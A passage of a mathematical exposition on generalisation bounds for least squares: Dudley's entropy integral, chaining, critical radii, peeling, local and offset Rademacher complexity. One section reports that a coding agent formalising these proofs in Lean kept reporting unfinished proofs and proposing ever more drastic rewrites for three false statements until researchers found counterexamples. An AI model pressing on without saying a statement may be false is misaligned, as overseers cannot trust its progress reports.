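Volker Strassen's contribution is harder to establish. Dudley recalled useful conversations with him about metric entropy but did not know whether Strassen had published anything on it. The Institute of Mathematical Statistics' obituary, *Richard (Dick) Dudley*, names Sudakov, Xavier Fernique and Strassen alongside Dudley as the people who changed the study of Gaussian processes in the late 1960s. Chaining is older than their work, and the lecture notes *Mathematical Statistics* credit Kolmogorov with pioneering it.

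Sudakov also proved a bound in the other direction, which Chen and Jin (2020), in *Random Processes and Chaining*, use in reverse to bound covering numbers. For Gaussian complexity, and with the constant from *Fifty years ago*, it reads

$$\text{complexity} \ge \frac{1}{2\sqrt2}\;\sup_{u>0}\; u\,\sqrt{\frac{\log N(u)}{n}}.$$

On a graph of $\sqrt{\log N(u)}$ against u, Dudley's upper bound is proportional to the area under the curve, and Sudakov's lower bound is proportional to the area of the largest rectangle that fits beneath it. For some classes, the true complexity is well below Dudley's bound.

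### What happens to the logarithm

For the class with metric entropy p log(1/ε), the integral is $\sqrt p$ times a number. Substituting $u = e^{-y^2}$ and integrating by parts gives

$$\int_0^1\sqrt{\log(1/u)}\,du = \int_0^\infty 2y^2e^{-y^2}\,dy = \int_0^\infty e^{-y^2}\,dy = \frac{\sqrt\pi}{2} \approx 0.886.$$

The chained bound is therefore about $10.6\sqrt{p/n}$, with no $\log n$. At radius $2^{-j}$ the entropy is $pj\log 2$, which grows linearly in $j$, but the links shrink in proportion to $2^{-j}$, so the sum over scales stays bounded without a $\log n$ factor.

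| Scale j | Radius $2^{-j}$ | $\sqrt{\text{entropy}/p}$ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.18 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 1.44 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 1.67 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 2.63 | 0.003 |

The products over all scales add up to 1.12, and the first four make up almost nine tenths of that. The single-scale bound multiplies the entropy of the finest cover by the diameter of the whole class, whereas chaining multiplies it only by the length of the shortest links.

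The order $\sqrt{p/n}$ is right for this class, so the log n in the single-scale bound is an artifact of the proof. If the entropy equals p log(1/ε), Sudakov's inequality at $u = e^{-1/2}$ shows that the Gaussian complexity is at least $0.15\sqrt{p/n}$. For a linear example, let F be the set of functions with $\|f\|_n \le 1$ in a p-dimensional linear space. The supremum of Z is then $1/\sqrt n$ times the length of the projection of the sign vector onto a p-dimensional subspace. The expected squared length is at most p, so the complexity is at most $\sqrt{p/n}$.

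The chained bound has a larger constant, however. Without its small leftover, the single-scale bound is $\sqrt{\log n}\,\sqrt{p/n}$, which exceeds the chained bound of $10.6\sqrt{p/n}$ only when log n is greater than about 113, or n greater than $10^{49}$. The single-scale bound is therefore smaller for any data set that could exist. Kakade, in *Dudley's Theorem and Packing Numbers*, makes the same comparison with a factor of 2 in the single-scale bound, which lowers the threshold to log n = 28, still more than a trillion observations. The chained bound can also be tightened. Its links start at scale 1, so the integral could stop at 1/2, which would lower the threshold from 113 to about 57. Chaining improves the rate as n tends to infinity, and the direct calculation for the linear example suggests that most of the 10.6 is slack in the proof.

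Chaining improves the bound more in Kakade's other example, the non-decreasing functions with values between −1 and 1. He bounds their metric entropy by (1/ε) log n, since it is enough to record at which of the n inputs the function crosses each of about 1/ε levels. A single scale gives a complexity of order $(\log n/n)^{1/3}$, and chaining gives $\sqrt{\log n/n}$. The power of n improves, but a logarithm remains. The factor log n multiplies the entropy at every radius, so its square root factors out of the integral.

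Networks have logarithms of both kinds. When the weights are at most K, the entropy bound is of order $W^2L$ times the sum of the precision part, log(1/ε), and the depth part, L log((W+1)K). Since $\sqrt{a+b} \le \sqrt a + \sqrt b$, the entropy integral is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{W^2L}\,\left(\frac{\sqrt\pi}{2} + \sqrt{L\log\big((W+1)K\big)}\right).$$

Chaining reduces the precision part to a constant and leaves the depth part unchanged. For W = 100, L = 10 and K = 1, the two terms in the bracket are 0.9 and 6.8. When the weights are unlimited, the entropy bound for clipped networks is proportional to $W^2L^2\log(WL)\log(1/\varepsilon)$, and chaining removes log(1/ε) but not log(WL). If the depth grows like a power of n, log(WL) is of order log n, so a logarithm remains in the complexity even after the best use of Dudley's integral.

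### When the integral diverges

Some classes are so large that the integral is infinite. If the metric entropy grows like $\varepsilon^{-\rho}$, where ρ is the entropy exponent, the integrand is $u^{-\rho/2}$, whose integral near zero is finite only for ρ < 2. A Hölder ball with smoothness α and d inputs has ρ = d/α, so the integral is infinite when α ≤ d/2.

The remedy is to stop the chain at a positive radius and accept a leftover. Given a cutoff ε below 1/4, choose J so that $\varepsilon_{J+1}$ lies between ε and 2ε. The leftover $\varepsilon_J$ is then at most 4ε, and

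$$\mathbb{E}\sup_{f\in F} Z(f) \le 4\varepsilon + \frac{12}{\sqrt n}\int_\varepsilon^1\sqrt{\log N(u)}\,du.$$

Since ε is free, we can choose the value that makes the right-hand side smallest. *Note on Refined Dudley Integral Covering Number Bound* compares this form with the single-scale bound for exponents below, at and above 2. Working out the two bounds for functions with slope at most 1 gives these rates, up to constants:

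| Inputs d | Exponent ρ | One scale | Chaining with a cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $n^{-1/3}$ | $n^{-1/2}$ |
| 2 | 2 | $n^{-1/4}$ | $(\log n)\,n^{-1/2}$ |
| 4 | 4 | $n^{-1/6}$ | $n^{-1/4}$ |

When the entropy exponent ρ is below 2, the coarse scales dominate the integral, and we can set the cutoff to zero. Above 2, the fine scales dominate, and the best cutoff, of order $n^{-1/\rho}$, determines the rate. At exactly 2, the integrand is 1/u, so every halving of the radius contributes the same amount. About $\tfrac12\log_2 n$ halvings fit between 1 and $1/\sqrt n$, so the integral introduces a logarithm that was not in the entropy. Networks with p parameters have entropy p log(1/ε), so their integral converges without a cutoff.

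### Why this is still a slow rate

A standard argument turns this bound on the complexity of the whole class into a bound on prediction error. If the observations are bounded, the average squared error on the data differs from its expected value by at most a constant times the complexity, for all functions in F at once. The least-squares estimator therefore has a stochastic error of order $\sqrt{p/n}$.

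A stochastic error bound of $\sqrt{p/n}$ is much too large. For example, targets with slope at most 1 on the unit interval can be fitted with piecewise linear functions that have p evenly spaced breakpoints. These functions form a linear space whose dimension is of order p, and their squared approximation error is of order $p^{-2}$. Balancing $p^{-2}$ against $\sqrt{p/n}$ gives a rate of $n^{-2/5}$, whereas the minimax rate is $n^{-2/3}$. The single-scale bound would give $(\log n/n)^{2/5}$. At n = $10^6$, with all constants set to one, the single-scale rate is 0.011, the chaining rate is 0.0040 and the minimax rate is 0.0001. Chaining removes the logarithm, but its rate is still 40 times the minimax value because the exponent is wrong. If the stochastic error were p/n instead, the balance would give $n^{-2/3}$.

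### Checking the theorem by computer

The proof above is short partly because the process Z is so simple. The general theorem, for an arbitrary sub-Gaussian process, needs conditions that lecture notes often pass over. Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026), in *AI4SLT*, wrote it out in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Their statement has a random variable $X_t$ for each point t of a set S, with a distance d between points. The hypotheses are these:

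- S is totally bounded, meaning that finitely many balls cover it at every radius, and its diameter is at most D, where D > 0. Distinct points may be at distance zero.
- For some σ > 0, all points s and t, and every real λ, $\mathbb{E}\,e^{\lambda(X_s-X_t)} \le e^{\lambda^2\sigma^2d(s,t)^2/2}$, and the exponential on the left is integrable.
- Every $X_t$ is measurable, and some point $t_0$ in S has $X_{t_0} = 0$ for every outcome.
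- For every outcome, $X_t$ is a continuous function of t on S.
- The entropy integral from 0 to D is finite.

The conclusion is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\sup_{t\in S}X_t \le 12\sqrt2\,\sigma\int_0^D\sqrt{\log N(u)}\,du.$$

The constant is about 17, which is larger than 12 even though Zhang and colleagues use a more efficient chain. They define each coarse centre as the one nearest to the next finer centre rather than to the original point. Each link then has length at most the coarser radius, and its finer end determines the whole link, so there are fewer links to count. But their covering number allows centres outside S, while the chain needs centres inside it. Moving the centres inside can double the radius, which introduces a factor of 2 into the bound. The constant 12 applies to covers with centres inside the class, so the two constants are not directly comparable.

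For Rademacher sums, Cauchy–Schwarz bounds the remainder directly. A general process has no such bound, so Zhang and colleagues prove the inequality first for finite sets of centres, then for a countable dense set, and finally, by continuity, for all of S. The second step uses Fatou's lemma, which requires non-negative variables, but the supremum over a finite set of centres can be negative. They therefore subtract a random variable that makes the difference non-negative and cancels when they take expectations.

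According to Zhang and colleagues, textbook versions of Dudley's theorem typically skip the integrability conditions or don't state the constant. A proof in Lean needs these conditions, because Lean assigns the value 0 to the integral of a non-integrable function, which would make an inequality about that integral uninformative. Their least-squares theorems needed two further conditions that textbooks usually omit. The supremum of the noise process must be integrable at each radius used in the proof, and the class must contain functions at the particular distance from the target where the proof derives a contradiction. The conditions for Dudley's bound hold for clipped networks on a fixed sample. The vectors of n fitted values form a bounded set in n-dimensional space, so the set is totally bounded and the entropy integral is finite, and Z is continuous because it is a finite sum.

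*Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) separately proves the cutoff form for Rademacher complexity in Lean, with constants 4 and 12 and an integral that stops at half the largest norm in the class. It bounds the supremum without the absolute value and proves separate lemmas to convert between the two versions. Zhang and colleagues describe their library as built from scratch. Sonoda and colleagues say that Zhang and colleagues' library started partly from a small amount of existing Lean code, including some of Sonoda and colleagues' own, but still regard it as an independent development.

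The library of Zhang and colleagues has about 30,000 lines. The three researchers planned the proofs, and Claude Code, a coding agent made by the company Anthropic, wrote most of the details over some 500 hours of supervised work. Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement as written, but cannot tell whether it is the statement that somebody meant to prove. In the library as a whole, the researchers caught three false statements that had survived several rounds of checking by the AI:

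- One bound needed control of the ratio N(ε)/N(2ε), which total boundedness does not provide. For example, m points at distance 1 from one another need m balls of radius 0.4, but a single ball of radius 0.8 around their midpoint covers them all.
- Another statement asserted that at least one of two conditions always holds, and for some parameter values neither did.
- The third used a rectangle as an upper bound for the integral of a function that was not monotone. Dudley's proof also compares rectangles with an integral, which is legitimate there because covering numbers never increase with the radius.

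In each case the agent kept reporting an unfinished proof and proposed ever more drastic rewrites, until a person constructed a counterexample.

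## Why does squared loss allow a rate faster than one over root n?

Moving a fitted function a distance $e$ away from the target adds about $e^2$ to its squared error on the data, while fitting the noise can reduce that error by an amount that grows only in proportion to $e$. The reduction can exceed the increase only near the target, and the distance at which the two are equal determines the stochastic error. A bound on the complexity of the whole class does not account for this, so it allows for the function that fits the noise best, however far that function is from the target.

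For example, let the target be zero and let F consist of the constants between −1 and 1. The correlation of the noise with a constant c is c times the average noise $\bar\xi$, which has size about $\sigma/\sqrt n$. The largest correlation over F is $|\bar\xi|$, so a global bound is of order $\sigma/\sqrt n$. But least squares picks $c = \bar\xi$ (if that lies between −1 and 1), with squared error $\bar\xi^2$, about $\sigma^2/n$.

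### The basic inequality

Let f be any function in F. Later we choose the one closest to the target. Since $\hat f$ minimises the squared error on the data,

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(\hat f(X_i)-Y_i\big)^2 \le \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(f(X_i)-Y_i\big)^2.$$

Substitute $Y_i = f_0(X_i)+\xi_i$ and expand. The squares of the noise cancel, which leaves the basic inequality:

$$\|\hat f-f_0\|_n^2 \le \|f-f_0\|_n^2 + \frac2n\sum_{i=1}^n \xi_i\big(\hat f(X_i)-f(X_i)\big).$$

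The error on the sample is at most the approximation error of f plus twice the correlation of the noise with the difference $\hat f - f$. If training stops short of the minimum, the bound increases by the gap.

Suppose that F is a linear space of dimension p and contains the target. We can then take $f = f_0$. Write $e = \|\hat f-f_0\|_n$. The projection argument given earlier for random signs also works for the noise, and it bounds the correlation by about $e\,\sigma\sqrt{p/n}$. Hence, roughly,

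$$e^2 \le 2e\,\sigma\sqrt{p/n}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad e^2 \le \frac{4\sigma^2p}{n}.$$

The error e appears squared on the left of the inequality and to the first power on the right, so dividing by e and squaring turns $1/\sqrt n$ into $1/n$. With σ = 1, p = 10 and n = 10,000, the bound is 0.004, while $\sqrt{p/n}$ is 0.032. The expected error of linear least squares on the sample is exactly $\sigma^2p/n$ when the p dimensions are distinguishable on the inputs, so the bound is only 4 times this value.

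### The critical radius

A class of networks has no such projection, so we bound the correlation over differences of limited size instead. Let H contain the functions $a(f-g)$ for all f and g in F and all a between 0 and 1. For fixed inputs, define the local complexity

$$G(\delta) = \mathbb{E}\sup_{g\in H,\ \|g\|_n\le\delta}\left|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\xi_i\,g(X_i)\right|.$$

The critical radius is the smallest δ > 0 with $G(\delta)\le\delta^2$. For the linear space, $G(\delta)\le\sigma\delta\sqrt{p/n}$, so the critical radius is at most $\sigma\sqrt{p/n}$.

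The factor a makes H star-shaped, which means that H contains the whole segment from zero to each of its functions. Adding these segments to a class gives its star hull. In a star-shaped class, G(δ)/δ never increases with δ. To see this, take $\delta_1\le\delta_2$ and any g in H with $\|g\|_n\le\delta_2$. The function $(\delta_1/\delta_2)g$ also lies in H, its norm is at most $\delta_1$, and its correlation with the noise is $\delta_1/\delta_2$ times that of g. Taking the supremum over g gives

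$$\frac{\delta_1}{\delta_2}\,G(\delta_2)\le G(\delta_1), \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{G(\delta_2)}{\delta_2}\le\frac{G(\delta_1)}{\delta_1}.$$

The inequality $G(\delta)\le\delta^2$ is the same as $G(\delta)/\delta\le\delta$. As $\delta$ grows, the left side never increases and the right side grows without limit, so the inequality holds at some radius and at every larger one.

Without the scaled copies, the definition could fail badly. Suppose the differences were the zero function and a huge number of functions of norm 1/2. For δ < 1/2 only the zero function would remain, so the local complexity would be zero and every such δ would satisfy the inequality, although least squares might well pick a function at distance 1/2. With the scaled copies, $G(\delta)=2\delta\,G(1/2)$ for δ up to 1/2, and the critical radius becomes 2G(1/2), provided this is at most 1/2.

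Taking the star hull increases the entropy only slightly. Yang and Zhou cover the hull by combining a cover of the class with a grid for the scaling factor a. For functions bounded by B, this adds a term of order log(1 + B/ε) to the entropy, about as much as one extra parameter would. A class of networks whose weights are constrained only to lie between −K and K is already star-shaped, because multiplying the last layer's weights and bias by a multiplies the output by a. Clipping can destroy this property. If a function is clipped at 1, then half of the clipped function is flat at height 1/2 wherever the clipping took effect, and the clipped class need not contain it.

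### Proof by rescaling

Yang and Zhou's proof follows one in Wainwright's textbook *High-Dimensional Statistics*. Fix any δ with $G(\delta)\le\delta^2$, let $g=\hat f-f$, and let Z be the supremum in the definition of G(δ) before taking the expectation. If $\|g\|_n\le\delta$, the triangle inequality already gives

$$\|\hat f-f_0\|_n^2\le2\|f-f_0\|_n^2+2\delta^2.$$

Otherwise, shrink g to norm δ. The function $\delta g/\|g\|_n$ lies in H, so its correlation with the noise is at most Z. Scaling back up gives

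$$\left|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\xi_i\,g(X_i)\right|\le\frac{\|g\|_n}{\delta}\,Z.$$

The mean of Z is at most $\delta^2$, and Z rarely goes far above its mean. Moving the noise vector by a Euclidean distance t changes Z by at most $\delta t/\sqrt n$. If the observations lie between −B and B, a concentration inequality for convex functions with this property bounds the probability of $Z>2\delta^2$ by $e^{-n\delta^2/(32B^2)}$. Outside that event the correlation is at most $2\delta\|g\|_n$, and the basic inequality becomes

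$$\|\hat f-f_0\|_n^2\le\|f-f_0\|_n^2+4\delta\|g\|_n\le\|f-f_0\|_n^2+16\delta^2+\tfrac14\|g\|_n^2.$$

Since $\|g\|_n^2\le2\|\hat f-f_0\|_n^2+2\|f-f_0\|_n^2$, half of the left-hand side reappears on the right. Moving it across gives

$$\|\hat f-f_0\|_n^2\le3\,\|f-f_0\|_n^2+32\,\delta^2.$$

Only the concentration step needs bounded noise, and Yang and Zhou point out that normal noise and some other sub-Gaussian noise would also work there. Zhang and colleagues checked a version for normal noise in Lean, assuming that F contains the target and that the differences $f-f_0$ form a star-shaped class. Their critical inequality has $\delta^2/2$ in place of $\delta^2$. For every t ≥ δ, the squared error on the sample is below 16tδ, except with probability $e^{-nt\delta/(2\sigma^2)}$. They applied this bound to linear regression with a data matrix of rank r and obtained an error of order $\sigma^2r/n$,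 with a failure probability that decreases exponentially in r.

### Proof by peeling

Peeling gives the same kind of bound without shrinking any function. It divides the differences into shells, $2^k\delta<\|g\|_n\le2^{k+1}\delta$ for k = 0, 1, 2, …, and bounds the noise in each shell separately. This requires the expected correlation in the shell with outer radius u to be at most of order uδ. Star-shapedness implies this because $G(u)/u\le G(\delta)/\delta\le\delta$, but a direct entropy calculation at each radius can also establish it. Every g in that shell has norm above u/2, so the expected correlation is at most a constant times $\delta\|g\|_n$.

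About log(1/δ) shells need such a bound at the same time, but for least squares this does not introduce a logarithm. The left side of the basic inequality is of order $u^2$ in a shell of radius u, so the argument still holds if the correlation with the noise there exceeds its expected value by a small multiple of $u^2$. For normal noise, the probability of a larger excess is at most $e^{-cnu^2/\sigma^2}$. These probabilities fall so quickly as u grows that their sum is of the same order as the term for the innermost shell, provided that $n\delta^2$ is at least of order $\sigma^2$.

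Xu and Zeevi (2020), in *Towards Problem-dependent Optimal Learning Rates*, use peeling for general losses and give every shell the same failure probability. Their bound therefore contains a term of order log log n, the logarithm of the number of shells. If n is a million and the squared radii run from $n^{-4}$ to 1, there are about 80 shells, and the union bound adds only log 80, or about 4.4, to the logarithm of one over the failure probability.

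### From observed inputs to new ones

The bound so far concerns the n observed inputs, but the prediction error is an average over new ones. A function can be small on the sample and large elsewhere. For example, a function might equal h on a region that a new input hits with probability 1/n, and zero outside it. With probability about 37%, no observed input falls in the region, so the sample norm is zero even though the mean square over new inputs is $h^2/n$. This mean square can reach 100 if heights up to $10\sqrt n$ are possible, but it is at most $b^2/n$ if no function exceeds b in absolute value.

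A second critical inequality extends this to a whole class. Let the class be star-shaped with all its functions between −b and b, and let R(ε) be its local Rademacher complexity, defined like G but with random signs in place of the noise. Yang and Zhou take from Wainwright the result that, if $R(\varepsilon)\le\varepsilon^2/b$, then

$$\|g\|^2\le2\,\|g\|_n^2+\varepsilon^2\quad\text{for all } g \text{ in the class at once},$$

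except with probability at most $c_1e^{-c_2n\varepsilon^2/b^2}$. The usual proof compares the sample average of $g^2$ with its mean, and it uses the bound b twice. On the interval from −b to b, the square has slope at most 2b, so the Rademacher complexity of the squares is at most 2b times that of the functions. This is the contraction inequality. The variance of $g(X)^2$ is also at most $b^2\|g\|^2$, so functions with a small norm have squares that fluctuate little.

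Truncation supplies the bound b. If the target lies between −B and B, Yang and Zhou write

$$\|T_B\hat f-f_0\|^2\le2\|T_B\hat f-T_Bf\|^2+2\|T_Bf-f_0\|^2\le2\|T_{2B}(\hat f-f)\|^2+2\|f-f_0\|^2.$$

The second step holds because two values clipped at B differ by no more than the original values did, and never by more than 2B. The comparison of norms now applies to $T_{2B}(\hat f-f)$, which lies between −2B and 2B. On the sample, clipping only reduces the size of a difference, so $\|T_{2B}(\hat f-f)\|_n\le\|\hat f-f\|_n$, and the first critical radius controls the right-hand side. If f lies within A of the target everywhere, following the constants through gives

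$$\|T_B\hat f-f_0\|^2\le34A^2+256\,\delta^2+2\,\varepsilon^2.$$

The first step does not use the bound on the networks' outputs. It needs the unclipped $\hat f$, because the basic inequality requires $\hat f$ to minimise the error on the data, and the clipped version may not. It is therefore valid to fit first and clip afterwards. The first radius is proportional to the noise in the linear example and is zero when the data are noiseless. The second radius depends on b and remains even without noise, because exact measurements at n inputs do not determine the function elsewhere.

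### Bounding the variance by the excess risk

Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson's *Local Rademacher complexities* (2005) and Koltchinskii's *Local Rademacher complexities and oracle inequalities in risk minimization* (2006) localise the loss itself, which also covers losses other than the square. Suppose that F contains the target and that F's functions and the observations all lie between −B and B. The excess loss of f at one observation is

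$$h_f=(f(X)-Y)^2-(f_0(X)-Y)^2=\big(f(X)-f_0(X)\big)\big(f(X)+f_0(X)-2Y\big).$$

Its mean is the excess risk $\|f-f_0\|^2$. The second factor is at most 4B in absolute value, so

$$\operatorname{Var}(h_f)\le16B^2\,\|f-f_0\|^2=16B^2\,\mathbb{E}[h_f].$$

A function with a small excess risk therefore has an excess loss with a small variance, so its sample average is close to its mean. Not every loss has this property. IDEA lab's *Localization analysis* (2026), a set of lecture slides from Seoul National University, treats the condition that the variance is at most a constant times the κ-th power of the excess risk, where 0 < κ ≤ 1. The variance then contributes a term of order $n^{-1/(2-\kappa)}$ to the error. This term is of order $1/n$ for squared loss, where κ = 1, and approaches $1/\sqrt n$ as κ tends to zero.

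The slides motivate localisation by applying a global argument repeatedly. Talagrand's concentration inequality bounds the largest gap between means and sample averages over a class by twice its expected value, plus a term proportional to the square root of the largest variance divided by n, plus a term of order 1/n. Applied to all of F, it shows that the excess risk of $\hat f$ is at most some $r_1$, so $\hat f$ lies in the smaller class of functions with excess risk at most $r_1$. The variances are smaller in this class, so the same inequality gives a smaller bound $r_2$, and so on. Suppose that each round replaces r by $\sqrt{r/n}$, ignoring constants. If n = $10^6$ and r starts at 1, the next bounds are 0.001, 0.000032, 0.0000056 and 0.0000024, and they approach $10^{-6}$, which is 1/n.

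The limit is a fixed point, which we can find without iterating. Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson work with sub-root functions, which are non-negative, non-decreasing functions ψ for which $\psi(r)/\sqrt r$ never increases. If r is a squared radius, this is the same property as G(δ)/δ never increasing. A sub-root function that is not identically zero has exactly one positive fixed point, and applying the function repeatedly gives a sequence that converges to it monotonically and quickly. Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson allow ψ to be random, so we can estimate the fixed point from the data.

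Xu and Zeevi restate the main theorem as follows. Let T(h) be a measure of size that is at most b times the mean of h, for every excess loss h. With high probability, let ψ(r) bound the gap between mean and sample average over all h with T(h) ≤ r, and let $r^*$ solve $r=b\,\psi(r)$. For squared loss we can take $T(h_f)=16B^2\|f-f_0\|^2$ and b = $16B^2$. With one choice of a free constant, the theorem says that, with high probability and for all h at once,

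$$\mathbb{E}[h]-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^nh(X_i,Y_i)\le\frac12\,\mathbb{E}[h]+\frac{100\,r^*}{b}.$$

The average loss of $\hat f$ on the sample is no larger than the target's, so its average excess loss on the sample is at most zero. The excess risk of $\hat f$ is therefore at most $200r^*/b$.

Lu's *Empirical Process* gives a short version of the peeling argument behind this theorem. It divides each function's correlation with random signs by the function's mean plus r, then groups the functions into shells whose radii grow by factors of 4. A sub-root function ψ at most doubles when its argument is multiplied by 4, while the denominator roughly quadruples. The shells' contributions therefore decrease geometrically and add up to at most 4ψ(r)/r, however many shells there are.

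The theorem requires the complexity of the excess losses, which the contraction inequality bounds using the complexity of F, because changing the value of f(X) changes the loss by at most 4B times as much. Koltchinskii has a similar lemma for convex classes and more general losses. For a p-dimensional linear class, ψ(r) is of order $\sqrt{pr/n}$ and the excess risk is of order $B^2p/n$. Xu and Zeevi show that the theorem is loose for richer classes, whose ψ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{r}$. Their sharper version improves the bound at functions far from the fixed point, but the fixed point still determines the rate for squared loss.

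This approach treats squared loss like any other loss, so it needs a stronger assumption. The contraction step requires the loss to have a bounded slope, which for squared loss means the observations must be bounded. Lu lists this requirement as a limitation of local Rademacher complexity. The basic inequality avoids it by separating the noise from the functions, so it can handle normal noise.

### When the class is not convex

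The variance bound can fail if F does not contain the target $f_0$. Let $f^*$ be the function in F closest to $f_0$. The excess risk of f over $f^*$ is $\|f-f_0\|^2-\|f^*-f_0\|^2$. If F is convex, the directions from $f^*$ to $f_0$ and to any other f in F form an angle of at least 90 degrees, so the excess risk is at least $\|f-f^*\|^2$ and the variance bound still holds. A class that is not convex can contain two functions that are equally close to $f_0$ but far from each other, in which case the excess risk of one over the other is zero but the variance is not.

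A class of two functions is enough to bring back the slow rate. Let F contain only the constants 1 and −1, let the target be the constant $1/\sqrt n$, and let the noise be standard normal. The better choice is 1, but least squares picks −1 whenever the average of the observations is negative, which happens with probability 0.16. The wrong choice has an excess risk of

$$\left(1+\frac1{\sqrt n}\right)^2-\left(1-\frac1{\sqrt n}\right)^2=\frac4{\sqrt n},$$

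so the expected excess risk over the better function is about $0.63/\sqrt n$, although the class has only two members.

Classes of networks are not convex, since the average of two networks of width W generally needs width 2W. Yang and Zhou's bound still holds for them because its proof never uses convexity. The bound is consistent with the two-function example because it multiplies the approximation error, which is close to 1 in that example, by 3. This factor doesn't change the rate when the approximation error shrinks with n, as it does in the theorems for Hölder targets. But if the approximation error stays fixed, the bound doesn't show that least squares approaches the best network in the class.

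Liang, Rakhlin and Sridharan (2015), in *Learning with Square Loss*, deal with this by changing both the estimator and the measure of complexity. Their estimator fits least squares over F, then again over all the segments that join the first fit to functions in F. In the example, the second step can choose any constant between −1 and 1, so it picks the average of the observations and has an error of about 1/n. If F is convex, it already contains the segments, so the estimator is ordinary least squares.

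They bound the excess risk by an offset Rademacher complexity, which has the form

$$\mathbb{E}\sup_g\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big(s_i\,g(X_i)-c\,g(X_i)^2\Big)$$

for a fixed c > 0, with the supremum over suitable differences of functions. No radius appears, because the subtracted square already makes large differences unprofitable. The origin of the offset is easiest to see for ordinary least squares when F contains the target. Double the basic inequality with $f=f_0$, subtract $\|g\|_n^2$ from both sides, where $g=\hat f-f_0$, and the result is

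$$\|g\|_n^2\le\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big(4\,\xi_i\,g(X_i)-g(X_i)^2\Big).$$

For a p-dimensional linear space, completing the square shows that the expected supremum of the right-hand side is at most $4\sigma^2p/n$, the same bound as before.

For N functions, the offset gives a fast rate in two lines. If random variables $V_1,\dots,V_N$ satisfy $\mathbb{E}\,e^{\lambda V_j}\le1$ for some λ > 0, then the proof of the maximum inequality gives $\mathbb{E}\max_jV_j\le(\log N)/\lambda$. Let $V_j$ be the offset average for a function $g_j$ and take λ = 2cn. Since $\mathbb{E}\,e^{ts_i}\le e^{t^2/2}$,

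$$\mathbb{E}\,e^{\lambda V_j}\le\exp\left(\sum_{i=1}^n\big(2c^2g_j(X_i)^2-2c^2g_j(X_i)^2\big)\right)=1,$$

and the expected maximum is at most log N/(2cn). Without the offset, λ cannot be as large as a multiple of n, and the best choice gives only a multiple of $\sqrt{\log N/n}$.

### Fast rates from a single cover

Many papers on networks use neither a critical radius nor chaining. They cover the class once, in an argument that Ou and Bölcskei attribute largely to Schmidt-Hieber. Let N(η) be the covering number in the supremum norm, A the distance from the target to F, κ the optimisation gap and R a bound on the target and on all functions in F. For normal noise, Ou and Bölcskei prove that the expected prediction error is at most

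$$16(A^2+\kappa)+64(\sigma+\eta)\,\eta+800\,(\sigma+\sigma^2+R^2)\,\frac{\log N(\eta)+1}{n}.$$

Setting A = ε and κ = η = $\varepsilon^2$ gives the shorter bound used earlier for Lipschitz targets, of order $\varepsilon^2+(\log N(\varepsilon^2)+1)/n$.

The proof again bounds the noise first. Let $f_j$ be the centre nearest to $\hat f$. Replacing $\hat f$ by $f_j$ changes the expected correlation with the noise by at most ση. For the centre itself, Ou and Bölcskei divide the vector of values $f_j(X_i)-f_0(X_i)$ by its length. Given the inputs, this produces N fixed unit vectors, and the projection of standard normal noise onto each one is a standard normal variable. The expected value of the largest squared projection is at most 10 log N + 2. The correlation is therefore at most of order

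$$\sigma\eta+\sigma\,e\,\sqrt{\frac{\log N(\eta)+1}{n}},$$

where e is the root mean square error on the sample, up to a small correction of order η. The error again multiplies the noise term, so the algebra of the linear example gives $e^2$ of order $\sigma^2\log N/n$. Dividing by the length has the same effect as shrinking the difference to the critical radius.

The comparison between observed and new inputs needs the Bernstein-type variance argument. For a centre $f_j$, let

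$$Z_i=\frac{\big(f_j(X_i)-f_0(X_i)\big)^2}{4R^2}.$$

These variables lie between 0 and 1. Let μ be their mean. Since $Z_i^2\le Z_i$, their variance is at most μ, and the sample average has a standard deviation of at most $\sqrt{\mu/n}$. That is much smaller than μ itself once μ is well above 1/n. The average falls below half its mean with probability at most $e^{-n\mu/8}$, so when μ is somewhat larger than 8 log N/n, this is unlikely to happen for any of the N centres. Ou and Bölcskei prove the corresponding bound in expectation:

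$$\mathbb{E}\max_j\left(\mu_j-\frac2n\sum_{i=1}^nZ_{j,i}\right)\le\frac{8\log N}{n}.$$

The factor 2 plays the same role as the offset. It subtracts an extra copy of the average, which is about μ and is enough to outweigh a fluctuation whose variance is at most μ/n. An argument that uses only the fact that the variables lie between 0 and 1 must allow for a variance of constant size, so its bound is of order $\sqrt{\log N/n}$. For log N = 100 and n = $10^6$, the variance argument gives a bound of 0.0008, while Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range, gives about 0.007.

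A single cover is therefore enough for a fast rate, but it must be finer than the accuracy of the fit. The leftover term ση is linear in η, so η must be of order $\varepsilon^2$, not ε, to match a squared approximation error of $\varepsilon^2$. This only doubles the logarithm when the entropy is p log(1/ε), but it changes the rate when the entropy grows like a power of 1/ε. For example, if F is the set of functions on the unit interval with values between −1 and 1 and slope at most 1, the entropy at η is of order 1/η, and balancing η against 1/(ηn) gives $n^{-1/2}$ instead of the minimax rate $n^{-2/3}$. The argument also needs a finite cover in the supremum norm, which networks with unbounded weights do not have.

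If a class with p parameters has entropy p log(1/ε), a single cover at scale ε, where ε is a power of 1/n, gives a stochastic error of order p log n/n. For a p-dimensional linear space, the critical radius gives p/n, without the log factor.

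## What does rescaling the integral by the radius remove?

For a linear space, a projection argument gives the critical radius directly. For other classes we can bound the local complexity G(δ) with Dudley's integral, applied to the localised class F(δ) instead of all of F. Every function in F(δ) lies within δ of the reference function, so the integral stops at δ:

$$G(\delta) \le \frac{C}{\sqrt n}\int_0^\delta \sqrt{\log N(\varepsilon, F(\delta))}\;d\varepsilon,$$

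where C includes the noise level. The radius appears in the upper limit and may also appear in the covering number. To separate the two, substitute $\varepsilon = \delta u$, so that u is the resolution as a fraction of the radius. Then $d\varepsilon = \delta\,du$, and the critical inequality $G(\delta)\le\delta^2$ holds, after division by δ, as soon as

$$\frac{C}{\sqrt n}\int_0^1 \sqrt{\log N(\delta u, F(\delta))}\;du \le \delta.$$

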